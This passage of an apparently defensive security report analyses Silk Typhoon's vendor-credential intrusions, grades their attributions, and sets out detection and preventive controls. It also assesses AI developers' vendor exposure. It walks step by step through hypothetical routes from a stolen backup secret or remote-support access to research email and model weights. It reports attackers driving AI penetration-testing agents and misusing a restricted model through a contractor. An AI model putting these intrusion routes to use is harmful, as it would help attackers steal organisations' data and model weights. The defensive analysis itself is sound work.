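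China denies involvement. Its foreign ministry opposed the extradition and accused the United States of fabricating cases against Chinese citizens, and its spokesman Lin Jian criticised Italy's decision. As reported, the ministry offered no evidence that outsiders could check. It would probably have denied the charges whether or not they were true, so its statements hardly affect the strength of the case.

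Convicting Xu would establish nothing about the vendor intrusions, because the charges against him end in June 2021. SecurityWeek's *Alleged Chinese State Hacker Extradited to US* treats Hafnium, Silk Typhoon and Murky Panda as one group, which makes Xu sound like a suspect in the events of 2024 and 2025. In its announcements about Xu, the Justice Department uses only the name Hafnium, which is not on its list of aliases for APT27, and does not connect him with Yin or Zhou. The main link between his prosecution and theirs is Microsoft's decision to rename Hafnium Silk Typhoon, a name that may cover employees of several companies.

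### Grading the attributions

Outside the Treasury case, the attribution of the vendor intrusions depends on two security companies, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. Microsoft can see much of the relevant activity in its own cloud, but it named no vendors, so no victim can confirm or dispute its account. CrowdStrike investigated its three cases directly, and its findings agree with Microsoft's on targets and methods. That agreement is weaker evidence because Microsoft published first, so CrowdStrike's analysts could read its description before comparing the two groups. CrowdStrike's retraction over Commvault also showed that a confident attribution by an experienced company can be wrong or premature.

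The grades below go by public evidence alone. The FBI has the seized servers and may know much more than it has published.

| Attribution | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 Exchange campaign to hackers working for the MSS | Strong | Several governments agree, and prosecutors have given names, dates and details of messages, though no jury has heard them |
| The Treasury breach to hackers with ties to the Chinese state | Fairly strong | The Treasury's finding, the sanctions and the server evidence agree, but all come from the US government |
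| The Treasury breach to Yin himself | Moderate | Prosecutors tie him to the server account but have not shown publicly how, or who gave the commands |
| The Treasury breach to Silk Typhoon | Moderate | The methods match closely and the Justice Department's list of names supports it, but Microsoft did not make the link in its March 2025 report |
| The thefts from Microsoft's unnamed vendors to Silk Typhoon | Moderate | Microsoft is well placed to judge, but outsiders have no victim or technical record to check |
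| CrowdStrike's SaaS and solution-provider cases to Silk Typhoon | Moderate | CrowdStrike investigated them itself, but the match between its group and Microsoft's may be incomplete |
| The BRICKSTORM intrusions to Silk Typhoon | Weak | The methods are similar, but Google, which investigated them, keeps the groups apart |
| The Commvault breach to Silk Typhoon | Weak | There is a resemblance and suggestive timing, and CrowdStrike retracted the one direct claim |
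| Any vendor intrusion of 2024–2025 to Xu | None | Prosecutors have not accused him of one |

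## How could customers have detected the intrusions or limited the damage?

In the two cases with a public timeline, the victims first learned of the intrusion from another company. BeyondTrust noticed odd activity in its own service and told the Treasury. Microsoft noticed the intruder at Commvault and alerted Commvault, which told its customers. CrowdStrike has not disclosed who discovered the three intrusions it investigated.

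Customers may catch more intruders than these cases suggest, since an organisation that catches one early has little reason to announce it. At least one customer noticed an intrusion before its cloud provider did. In June 2023 it told Microsoft about unusual access to its email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft traced the activity to a different group, Storm-0558, which was opening mailboxes with forged authentication tokens. The customer had no malware to find, but it evidently had a record of who was reading its mail and checked that record.

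### Why ordinary defences miss a vendor's credential

Much security monitoring looks for repeated wrong passwords, unauthorized software and similar signs of trouble. An intruder with a stolen vendor credential signs in successfully every time and may not need to install anything.

The vendor's normal work also makes abuse hard to detect. Nightcopy, the invented backup company, reads all forty mailboxes at the dental practice every night. If the practice's administrator set an alert for any program that reads many mailboxes, Nightcopy would trigger it every night, and she would soon exempt Nightcopy. The alert would then also miss an intruder using Nightcopy's secret.

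Besides clearing logs, Silk Typhoon has changed timestamps on victims' systems, according to CrowdStrike. Investigators often search for files that appeared around the time of a break-in, so they may miss a file with a false date.

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can usually delete the logs stored there. Entra ID's audit log is safer because Microsoft holds it and gives administrators no way to delete entries. However, a Global Administrator could stop copies from going to the customer's own archive. The best protection is to copy logs immediately to a separate system that neither the vendor nor the everyday administrators can change.

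### Relays through homes and small offices

Even a simple rule could flag a sign-in to an American dental practice's email directly from Shanghai. Silk Typhoon avoids this by sending its traffic through a covert relay network, the hijacked routers, firewalls and storage devices mentioned earlier. Its commands may pass through several of these devices, such as a small office's router, and the victim's log records only the address of the last one, called the exit node.

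CrowdStrike says Silk Typhoon has probably used exit nodes in the same country as the victim. A rule that blocks foreign sign-ins would not stop those connections. Blocking known bad IP addresses doesn't help much, because each address belongs to a real household or business and the intruder can soon switch to another. Microsoft notes that more than one group may use the same covert network, so an address is weak evidence of who the intruder is. Silk Typhoon has sometimes used servers rented for short periods instead of a covert network.

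Relays are less useful for impersonating a program. The receptionist might well sign in from home, but Nightcopy's server should always sign in from the same data centre, so a sign-in from a household broadband connection would look strange to anyone who checked. The intruder could avoid this by working from Nightcopy's own server, because the dental practice would then see the usual address.

### Which traces remain?

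Most of the useful evidence is in Microsoft's logs, some of which customers have to switch on or pay for. The table gives the usual terms for a business using Microsoft 365, but they vary by licence and Microsoft sometimes changes them.

| Trace | Where to look | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| A new secret on a service principal | Entra audit log | Yes |
| A program signing in from an unfamiliar network or at an unusual time | Entra log of service principal sign-ins | Yes |
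| A backup program opening only a few mailboxes | Microsoft Graph activity log, or Microsoft 365's unified audit log | The Graph log is off, and needs a paid Entra licence and paid storage; the unified log is normally on |
| A user created by a partner | Entra audit log | Yes |
| A partner signing in without multifactor authentication | Entra sign-in log | Yes |
| Unusual activity by Entra Connect | Entra audit log, and logs on the server itself | Yes, but Microsoft's ready-made alerts need a paid product, Defender for Identity |

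A new secret is the easiest trace to check for. CrowdStrike advises customers to look in the audit log for "Add service principal credentials" entries. The customer should be able to explain each one, and a secret added to a program unused for months is especially suspicious. In CrowdStrike's solution-provider case, this check would have found the step that gave the intruders lasting access. It would probably have found nothing in the SaaS case, because the intruders used the provider's secret and didn't have to add anything in the customers' tenants.

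A customer can still check when and from where the provider's program signs in. If the program normally signs in at 2 a.m. from one data centre, a sign-in at 3 p.m. from somewhere else is reason to call the provider. Each sign-in record also has a session ID, which the customer can use to find out what the program did next.

A change in what the program reads can also reveal an intrusion. CrowdStrike gives the example of a backup application that normally opens many items and one day opens only a few. At the dental practice, Nightcopy might read only the owner's and the bookkeeper's mail in one session. Alerts for large downloads would miss this because the amount of data is unusually small. A patient intruder could avoid standing out this way by copying all forty mailboxes, but would have to move far more data.

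Customers can identify a solution provider's activity in their logs. According to CrowdStrike, when a provider's account creates a user, the network address in the audit entry contains at least one letter X. Sign-in records label the provider's staff "serviceProvider", so the customer can check whether they used multifactor authentication. In the case CrowdStrike described, the new user existed only temporarily, so the current list of users might have looked normal and the customer would have had to search the log.

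Entra Connect's activity should be fairly predictable, because the same server does the same synchronising job all day. Signs of a possible intrusion include unexpected password resets, a person logging on to that server directly, and the synchronising account signing in from elsewhere. Microsoft offers alerts for several of these, but warns that unrelated activity can also trigger them.

These logs would have shown the Treasury little, because the intruders worked through BeyondTrust's support service. The signs there would have been password resets that no administrator had requested and support sessions without a matching help-desk request. Comparing sessions with help-desk requests each morning is simple, and the intruders reportedly worked outside business hours, when there should have been few sessions. But they also controlled the service that held the session list, so the Treasury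 would have needed its own copy or records from the workstations.

#### How long the logs last

Entra normally keeps audit and sign-in records for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on its paid ones, unless the customer exports them. Commvault first said publicly that the intruder might have taken customers' application secrets on 4 May 2025, 73 days after Microsoft's first warning. CISA then told customers to review their Entra audit and sign-in logs and the unified audit log. By then, a Commvault customer relying on the standard 30 days would have had no Entra records from February or March. The unified log normally goes back about six months, so it might still have shown which mail the application read.

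#### Can alerts identify the group?

Unit 42 tested whether cloud alerts could identify the group behind an intrusion. It listed 12 cloud techniques that Silk Typhoon is known to use and found just over 50 alert rules that could detect at least one of them. It did the same for Muddled Libra, a criminal group known for tricking help desks, and found nearly 70 rules. Only three rules were on both lists. Unit 42 then counted alerts across 22 industries from June 2024 to June 2025 and concluded that security teams could tell the two groups apart by the alerts they trigger.

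That conclusion seems too strong. The study compared whole industries with public reports of each group's targets, so it does not show who set off the alerts at any one organisation. It is also odd that the two groups share only three rules, since they have three techniques in common and Unit 42 says that a single technique can trigger many different alerts.

The study's advice on Muddled Libra is more useful. It recommends a closer look when more than ten different alerts associated with that group appear within 30 days. An odd sign-in, a new secret and an unfamiliar user in the same week are harder for an administrator to explain away than one odd sign-in.

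### How much time does a customer have?

A customer that reads its logs once a day may detect an intrusion too late to limit the damage. In its *Digital Defense Report* of October 2026, Microsoft said AI had cut from days to minutes the time attackers take to find credentials, move between systems and copy data, as Coker (2026) reported in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. Microsoft said the methods were not new and blamed an old failing, "too much standing access, too loosely enforced".

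Microsoft published an example involving service principals on 25 September. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes an attack driven by AI agents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The attackers compromised two service principals linked to the same tenant. They used one to look around and the other mainly to collect credentials and delete things.

The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that the attackers spent nearly 16 hours exploring, with just over 300 read operations from the first service principal. Then, in 35 minutes, they made more than 150 attempts to destroy resources or collect credentials. In about seven of those minutes, they tried to delete more than 100 storage accounts, most of which were lost. Their attempts to delete databases all failed, but only because they used a version of the command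 that Azure did not support.

The victim therefore had most of a day to notice the attackers but only minutes to stop them. They would not have been easy to notice, since one read every three minutes could pass for routine administration. An espionage group could be even harder to catch, because it has no reason to move on to the more conspicuous stage of the attack.

#### The ConnectWise attack

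An October 2026 attack on ConnectWise was much closer to Silk Typhoon's methods. ConnectWise sells IT management software, including a cloud backup service that plays the same role as Nightcopy. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. ARTEX is an open-source set of AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), ARTEX can direct an AI model through a whole attack, from first examining a target to stealing data, with little human input.

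Storm-0940 gained control of several ConnectWise application identities and used them to make 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against more than 2,250 tenants (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*).

These were attempts, and it is not clear how many tenants the group entered. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) says that in some tenants the group looked around and changed application credentials. Those changes could let it keep its access after the customer disconnected ConnectWise. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most targeting in the group's wider campaign failed, but in several cases the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. At that speed, an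 intrusion that began at the dental practice at one in the morning would finish before staff arrived.

Attackers also use ARTEX to find credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents searching GitHub for application secrets and then using the applications inside the organisations that owned them. Silk Typhoon was already using passwords that employees had leaked on GitHub, so a tool like this would speed that up. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups as examples of those abusing the tool, including Salt Typhoon but not Silk Typhoon.

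Customers can also automate their response, for instance by disabling a service principal as soon as it signs in from an unfamiliar network. A false alarm would then stop the program that uses it. A business might accept missing one night of backups, but not an interruption to its payroll or patient appointments.

### How the preventive controls work

Preventive controls limit what an intruder can do before anyone notices, but these cases show gaps in several of the controls below.

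#### Separate keys for each customer

If a vendor uses a different key for each customer, an attacker who steals one key can enter only that customer's systems. In Entra ID, this usually means that each customer registers the vendor's application in its own tenant and creates its own secret, as some of Commvault's customers did. The vendor also has to store the keys separately, because an attacker who gets into a place where they are all kept can steal every one.

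Some newer systems still rely on a shared credential. Microsoft now lets developers create identities for AI agents from a template called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker who adds a credential to a blueprint can sign in as every agent made from it, in any customer's tenant. Nightcopy's application registration had the same weakness.

#### Short-lived credentials

A stolen credential is less useful to an attacker if it soon expires. The simplest way to limit its life is to replace secrets regularly. After the Commvault breach, CISA recommended doing so at least every 30 days, but only a limited number of customers could follow this advice because Commvault controlled the secrets for the others.

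Software can replace secrets much more often. Doppler's *Dynamic Secrets Azure Service Principal* describes a service that creates a new application secret each time a program needs one and revokes it after a set period. The service presumably needs permission to add secrets to the application, so an intruder who took control of the service could create new ones. Federated credentials, which Commvault later adopted, avoid the need for a stored secret.

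#### Network restrictions

Entra ID can refuse a program's sign-in unless it comes from an approved IP address. This blocks sign-ins through a relay network of hijacked routers, because the routers' addresses aren't on the approved list. The intruder then has to work from the vendor's own machines, where the vendor is more likely to notice.

This works only for programs registered in a single tenant. It also requires a Workload ID Premium licence, which CISA notes costs extra.

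#### Narrow permissions

A program should have permission to read only the mailboxes it needs. Exchange Online lets an administrator restrict a program to particular mailboxes, and Microsoft recommends doing so for any program that must read mail. Microsoft also advises customers to remove permissions for full mailbox access that are no longer needed.

Some evidence suggests that limiting permissions slows intruders down. Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion by another group, Storm-2949, which tried to add its own credentials to a compromised service principal and failed because it lacked sufficient permissions. The group then went on looking for other applications to use, so the restriction blocked one route but did not end the attack.

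Narrow roles also depend on Microsoft enforcing them correctly. In February 2026 the security company Silverfort found that a role intended for managing AI agents could also change who owned ordinary service principals, according to Hackread's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Flaw Enabled Tenant Takeover via Privilege Escalation*. An owner can add secrets to a service principal and sign in as it. An organisation that had given somebody this role would have believed the role was safely limited. Microsoft had fixed the flaw everywhere by 9 April.

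#### Approval of each support session

A remote-support program can require the person at the computer to accept each session. Someone who has not reported a problem can refuse. At night, when nobody is there to answer, the program should reject sessions automatically, so technicians would have to arrange repairs to unattended machines in advance.

If an administrator can turn approval off in the support service, an intruder who controls the service can too. Approval would be a firmer barrier if the setting were on the customer's own computers, where the service couldn't change it.

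#### Expiring partner roles

A granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) relationship between a provider and its customer lasts up to two years, so its expiry mainly removes access for partners the customer has forgotten and does little to stop an attacker from using a recently stolen account.

A technician's administrator role should last for a single job. Microsoft sells a feature, Privileged Identity Management, that gives a technician the role only when she requests it and removes it after a few hours. The provider can also require a colleague to approve the request. An intruder who took over her account at night would then have to make a request that somebody might question. This protection is weak if technicians approve their own requests.

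#### Separation of the vendor's own accounts

A vendor can isolate the systems that serve customers from everything else it runs. BeyondTrust had separate AWS accounts, but the intruder used an asset in one to obtain a key to the other. The separation has to include credentials, so that an intruder who breaks into a test server or website can't obtain a key to the customers' systems from it. A managed service provider can do the equivalent by giving each technician a separate administrator account that is never used for email or on the technician's ordinary computer.

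### A vendor with 500 customers

Suppose Nightcopy now has 500 customers, each with one tenant. An intruder controls its backup server for ten days. Nightcopy then removes the intruder and rebuilds the server, but does not realise that the intruder copied any credentials, so it replaces none of them. Nightcopy's secrets last two years, and each had one year left when the intruder broke in.

Exposure can be measured in tenant-days, where one tenant-day is one tenant open to the intruder for one day. The middle column of the table assumes that the intruder copies whatever credentials are on the server and leaves at once, while the last column assumes that the intruder keeps control of the server for the full ten days.

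| Nightcopy's design | Copies and leaves | Stays for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| One shared secret | 500 tenants for a year: 182,500 tenant-days | The same |
| 500 secrets, all on one server | 500 tenants for a year: 182,500 | The same |
| 500 secrets, each on an isolated server | 1 tenant for a year: 365 | The same |
| One-hour tokens, one server | 40 tenants for up to an hour: less than 2 | 500 tenants for ten days: 5,000 |
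| One-hour tokens, isolated servers | 1 tenant for up to an hour: less than 1 | 1 tenant for ten days: 10 |

Cleaning the server doesn't protect customers who share a secret, because the intruder can use the copied secret from any computer until it expires. Giving each customer its own secret is no better if the intruder controls a server that holds all 500. Customers are safer if Nightcopy also isolates the servers, because the intruder then has to break into each one separately.

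In the fourth design, Nightcopy uses federated credentials, so it stores no secret, and each token its server receives gives access to one tenant for an hour. The figure of 40 assumes that the server is backing up 40 customers when the intruder copies its tokens. An intruder who leaves immediately after copying them can do much less damage under this design.

It helps much less if the intruder stays, because the intruder can get a new token whenever one expires. The server is designed to request fresh tokens for any customer at any time, and Entra ID cannot distinguish the intruder's requests from legitimate ones. At the rate Microsoft reported for the ConnectWise attack, requesting tokens for all 500 customers would take about ten seconds.

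The 97 per cent reduction, from 182,500 tenant-days to 5,000, overstates the benefit to the customers. Nightcopy's server reads all their mail every night, so the intruder could probably take everything of interest within the ten days. Short-lived tokens mainly protect the mail that arrives after Nightcopy has removed the intruder. That protection fails if Nightcopy's program has permission to add secrets in its customers' tenants, because the intruder could leave some behind, much as Storm-0940 did in the ConnectWise attack.

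If Nightcopy kept the shared secret but replaced it every 30 days, the intruder could use the latest copy for at most 30 days after leaving, rather than a year. But the intruder would receive each replacement while still on the server.

### Which controls would have helped?

The table applies the controls to the four cases. The judgements are partly guesswork, because the victims have not published details such as where they stored their keys or what those keys permitted.

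| Control | BeyondTrust and the Treasury | SaaS provider's secret | Commvault | Solution provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys, stored apart | Strong: a key for one customer could not have reset passwords at 17 | Strong | Strong, but Commvault stored copies of the customers' own secrets | None, though dividing staff by customer has a similar effect |
| Short-lived credentials | Some, once BeyondTrust had secured the first asset | Some, once the provider had removed the intruders | Some, for the same reason | Little: the intruders created their own secrets |
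| Network restrictions | Little: the intruder was already on a BeyondTrust machine | None: unavailable for shared applications | Some, for customers with their own applications and the paid licence | Some, for secrets added to the customer's own programs |
| Narrow permissions | Strong, if the key could not reset passwords | Some, if the program did not need to read mail | Little: a mail backup needs to read mail | Strong, if no technician was a Global Administrator |
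| Approval of each session | Strong, if the intruder could not switch it off | None | None | None |
| Expiring partner roles | None | None | None | Strong, if roles lasted only for a job |
| Separation of the vendor's accounts | Strong, if no key had crossed the boundary | Possibly strong | Possibly strong | Some, if technicians had separate administrator accounts |

No single control works well in all four cases. Separate keys come closest, but they don't help against a stolen administrator account. A customer with several kinds of vendor therefore needs several controls, and it can't implement all of them itself.

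Only the vendor can divide its keys, isolate its servers, separate its internal accounts or stop storing long-lived secrets. These controls would also have helped most in the BeyondTrust and SaaS cases. Some vendors let a customer register its own application, which avoids a shared secret and makes network restrictions possible. However, the customer then becomes responsible for replacing the secret and still depends on how safely the vendor stores its copy.

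The customer has more control over permissions and partner roles. The dental practice can refuse applications that request too many permissions, remove those it no longer uses, and end a partner relationship that includes Global Administrator rights. In CrowdStrike's solution-provider case, the customer could have cancelled the provider's DAP access before the intruders used it, although it might have needed help to set up a replacement. The provider decides whether its technicians hold partner roles all day or only while they are working on a job.

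Customers can require their approval for support sessions only if the product offers that option, and the vendor decides whether its own service can override a customer's decision. A department the size of the Treasury can require in its contract that the vendor offer approval and not override it, but a small customer such as a dental practice has to choose among standard products. Before signing up, the practice can at least ask whether a single credential gives access to every customer's systems and how quickly the vendor would tell customers if that credential were stolen.

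## How exposed are AI developers to attacks through their vendors?

Nobody has publicly reported that Silk Typhoon broke into an AI developer. But AI developers depend on the same kinds of vendor as the group's known victims. Between November 2025 and May 2026, other attackers took records of OpenAI's customers, stole credentials from OpenAI's code and reportedly used a restricted Anthropic model. Each time they got in through an outside company or outside software.

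The lack of a report that Silk Typhoon has attacked AI developers is only weak evidence that it has not. Most victims in the vendor cases are still unnamed, and an AI developer could be among them. An AI developer could also have had email stolen and not noticed before its logs expired.

Microsoft found Silk Typhoon looking for material on US government policy, legal process and law enforcement investigations. An AI developer has some of this material, because its policy staff write to officials about export controls and its lawyers answer police requests for users' data. Silk Typhoon might therefore want those two teams' email even if it has no interest in how the company trains its models.

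CrowdStrike includes technology companies among the group's main targets, but that category ranges from chip designers to makers of payroll software. In the vendor cases, the group used technology companies mainly to reach their customers. If American officials are right that some of China's state-backed hackers work for hire, those hackers' targets also depend on what buyers want, which can change quickly.

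### What could a stolen vendor credential reach?

AI developers don't publish complete lists of the software they use. Some publish lists of subprocessors, the outside companies that may handle customers' personal data. These lists exist mainly for privacy reasons, so they might include a customer-support platform but leave out the program the IT department uses to repair laptops.

The table therefore covers tools that any large technology company is likely to use, plus data-labelling firms, which hire people to write and grade examples for training AI models. The last column concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

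| Type of vendor | What a stolen credential could open | Possible route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, which checks who may sign in | Email, source code, customer records and cloud administrator rights | Direct, if weight storage relies on the same sign-ins |
| Privileged access management | Stored administrator passwords, including those for the cloud | Direct, if it stores a password for weight storage |
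| Remote support | Employees' computers, and whatever they are signed in to | Through an administrator's or researcher's computer |
| Device management, which installs software and settings on staff computers | All managed computers at once | The same |
| Backup | Email and files, and sometimes databases or whole servers | Usually none, unless the backups include the weights |
| Code hosting | Source code, and any passwords that engineers have left in it | Through automated jobs that can read the weights |
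| Monitoring, which collects logs and measurements from servers | Details of internal systems, and secrets that programs have logged by accident | Possible, if the vendor can send commands to servers that hold weights |
| Analytics | Customers' names, email addresses and use of a website | Usually none |
| Customer support | Customer records and conversations | Usually none |
| Data labelling | Training examples, instructions to graders, and sometimes access to unreleased models | Usually none, because using a model does not reveal its weights |

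These are upper limits. What an intruder could do depends on the permissions the developer has granted and on whether the vendor or the developer runs the tool.

Vendors of identity, privileged-access, remote-support and device-management tools pose the most risk, because their products are built to control other systems. A company with thousands of employees may well use only one tool of each kind, so an attacker with one stolen credential could reach the office computers of its research, policy and security teams.

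### From a backup application to research email

Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield keeps its email and documents in Microsoft 365 and its model weights in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nightcopy, the invented backup company, backs up the email and documents. An intruder has copied Nightcopy's application secret and uses it as follows:

1. The intruder uses the secret to get a Microsoft Graph token for Larkfield's tenant, as for any other Nightcopy customer.
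2. The token carries the two application permissions that Larkfield's administrator has granted. Mail.Read covers every mailbox, and Files.Read.All covers every file in OneDrive and SharePoint.
3. The intruder takes the researchers' email addresses from their published papers and asks Graph for the mail in those accounts.

The researchers' email might include plans for the next model, reports of weaknesses in its safeguards and results of failed experiments. Competitors rarely see such results, and could save months by learning which ideas not to try.

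To reach the weights after the third step, the intruder would need access to weight storage. Azure's storage service would reject the Graph token because it accepts only tokens issued for storage. The intruder could use Nightcopy's secret to request a storage token, but the service would still deny access to the files because Larkfield has never given Nightcopy's service principal any role there, such as Storage Blob Data Reader, which allows reading stored files.

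A mistake at Larkfield could remove that barrier. For example, an engineer might have emailed a colleague a working storage key, or an administrator might have let Nightcopy's program add secrets to other applications, including one that can read the weights.

But an intruder can find out what Larkfield is working on by reading its email, without taking the weights. The three steps are enough to reach the email, and they are essentially what CrowdStrike says Silk Typhoon did to the customers of a SaaS provider. A security team that watched only the weight storage would see nothing unusual.

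### From remote support to a cloud administrator

Larkfield also uses a remote-support service that the vendor hosts, and its program runs all the time on employees' computers. This time, the intruder has taken control of Larkfield's copy of the service, as an intruder did with the Treasury's:

1. Late in the evening, the intruder opens a support session on a cloud administrator's computer and runs commands there with full rights.
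2. The administrator is still signed in to Microsoft's administration websites. The intruder copies the tokens that the browser has stored for them, and so needs neither a password nor a code from the administrator's phone.
3. The administrator is a Global Administrator, so the intruder can now reset passwords, change groups and add secrets to applications in Larkfield's tenant. This does not yet include reading the weights, because Azure has a separate set of roles for servers and storage.
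4. Microsoft lets a Global Administrator switch on the right to assign roles in all of the organisation's Azure subscriptions. The intruder does so, then gives an account the Storage Blob Data Reader role on the weight storage.
5. The intruder signs in with that account and starts to copy the weights.

The intruder enters weight storage in the fourth step. If Larkfield keeps the weights in a separate tenant with its own administrators, that step fails, because a Global Administrator in the office tenant has no privileges there. If the weights are in another company's cloud, the outcome depends on how staff sign in. If they use Entra ID, the intruder may only need to add an account to the right group.

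Larkfield might also accept connections to the storage only from machines inside its research network. The intruder would then need access to one of those machines as well as the role. However, someone who can assign any role in Azure can usually give themselves permission to change the network rules too.

An intruder on a researcher's computer could skip the third and fourth steps if the researcher is signed in to the research network and her account can read the weights.

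The size of the weights would give Larkfield some time to react. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or more than nine days through a hacked home router with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. The intruder could shorten this by using many routers at once or a fast rented server, but moving that much data out of a research network is much easier to notice than copying a few hundred emails.

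### Which vendor incidents have affected AI developers?

#### Mixpanel and OpenAI's customers

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to track use of the website where developers manage their access to its models. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had exported customer data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the data on 25 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

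The data could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems and account or organisation IDs. It did not include passwords, API keys, payment details or anything users had sent to the models. OpenAI first said those affected were users of its API, then added in December that they included some ChatGPT users, such as people who had written to its help centre.

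The theft was limited, but the data could help someone convincingly impersonate OpenAI in messages to the people who manage a company's account. OpenAI warned users about phishing and stopped using Mixpanel. Its notice does not name an attacker, and neither company's role in the incident indicates who the attacker was.

#### Salesloft Drift and the vendors' own vendors

The August 2025 thefts through Drift, a website chatbot sold by the software company Salesloft, affected many companies that could plausibly supply AI developers, but no AI developer is a confirmed victim.

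Drift's customers had connected it to their other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. Drift held a token for each connection, and an attacker stole these tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the attacker exported large amounts of Salesforce data between about 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Google calls the attacker UNC6395 and did not link it to a country in that report.

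The attacker also stole tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and hundreds of other services, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The OpenAI tokens presumably belonged to companies that had connected their own OpenAI accounts to Drift, so the theft does not show that OpenAI was breached. Google, another major AI developer, said it had never been a Drift customer. The attacker read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but these belonged to organisations that had connected them to Drift.

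A public tally, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, describes about thirty victims. They include BeyondTrust and CyberArk (privileged access management), Rubrik (backup), Tanium (device management), Dynatrace (monitoring) and JFrog (code storage and distribution). None of the victims it describes is an AI developer, but the attacker stole data from hundreds of organisations, and an AI developer could be among those that have not disclosed the theft.

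Most of the listed companies lost business contact details or the text of support requests, and many said that their products were unaffected. Stolen support requests could still be dangerous because customers sometimes include passwords in them. Elastic, a search-software company, found potentially valid credentials in a few emails that the attacker may have read. An attacker could steal an AI developer's password this way through a chatbot that a vendor's sales team uses, even if the developer has never heard of the chatbot.

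#### Mercor and training data

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected credentials from the computers it ran on. Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026).

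Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It is not clear how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at the security company Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with the gang.

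Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach at the data vendor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). One class action concerned more than 40,000 people. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven such lawsuits over the exposure of contractors' data, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

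The harm to contractors is better documented than the harm to AI developers. Early reports that the intruders had taken customers' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed. If the reports were right, the loss could be serious, because instructions to graders show what a developer wants its next model to do well, and the grades show where the current one fails. Screenshots of contractors' work might reveal some of the same information.

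#### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

Information from the Mercor breach may have contributed to another incident within weeks. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access so that they could improve their security first.

Members of a private Discord chat group reportedly started using the model that same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member had access through their job with an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks.

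Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had gained access to a model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, the company had found no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. The group reportedly could use the model but did not have its weights. Anthropic can stop this kind of use by cutting off access, which would not work if the group had a copy of the weights.

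David Lindner, security chief at the software-security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. The article gives no evidence for his guess. But a state could also recruit or hack a contractor, and would have more reason than the Discord group to keep it secret.

#### TanStack and OpenAI's source code

On 11 May 2026, TeamPCP published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a free set of tools for building websites. The code infected two OpenAI employees' computers, and the attackers stole credentials from the company's internal code repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*.

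OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence that user data was accessed, that its production systems or intellectual property were compromised, or that its software was changed. OpenAI also replaced the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine and told users to update those applications by 12 June.

The incident offers some public evidence of how well an AI developer separates staff computers from its most important systems. Attackers put malicious code on two employees' machines and stole credentials, but OpenAI found no sign that they reached its production systems. This was not a very hard test, however. TeamPCP's worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected developers at many companies at once. An espionage group that had chosen OpenAI would probably have spent longer studying what the credentials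 gave access to. OpenAI also published its findings only two days after the attack.

In the LiteLLM and TanStack incidents, attackers poisoned software, whereas Silk Typhoon mostly abused vendors' legitimate access. But the malicious code in both incidents targeted credentials, which an attacker could then use much as Silk Typhoon used that access. No public evidence connects Silk Typhoon to any of the five incidents.

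### How interested is China in AI developers?

The best public example of a suspected Chinese group targeting an AI developer's own staff dates from 2024. SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI employees support requests with malware attached. Fortune (2024) reported that the malware could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI's security controls stopped the emails before they reached the employees' work accounts. It also reported that American prosecutors had charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese company.

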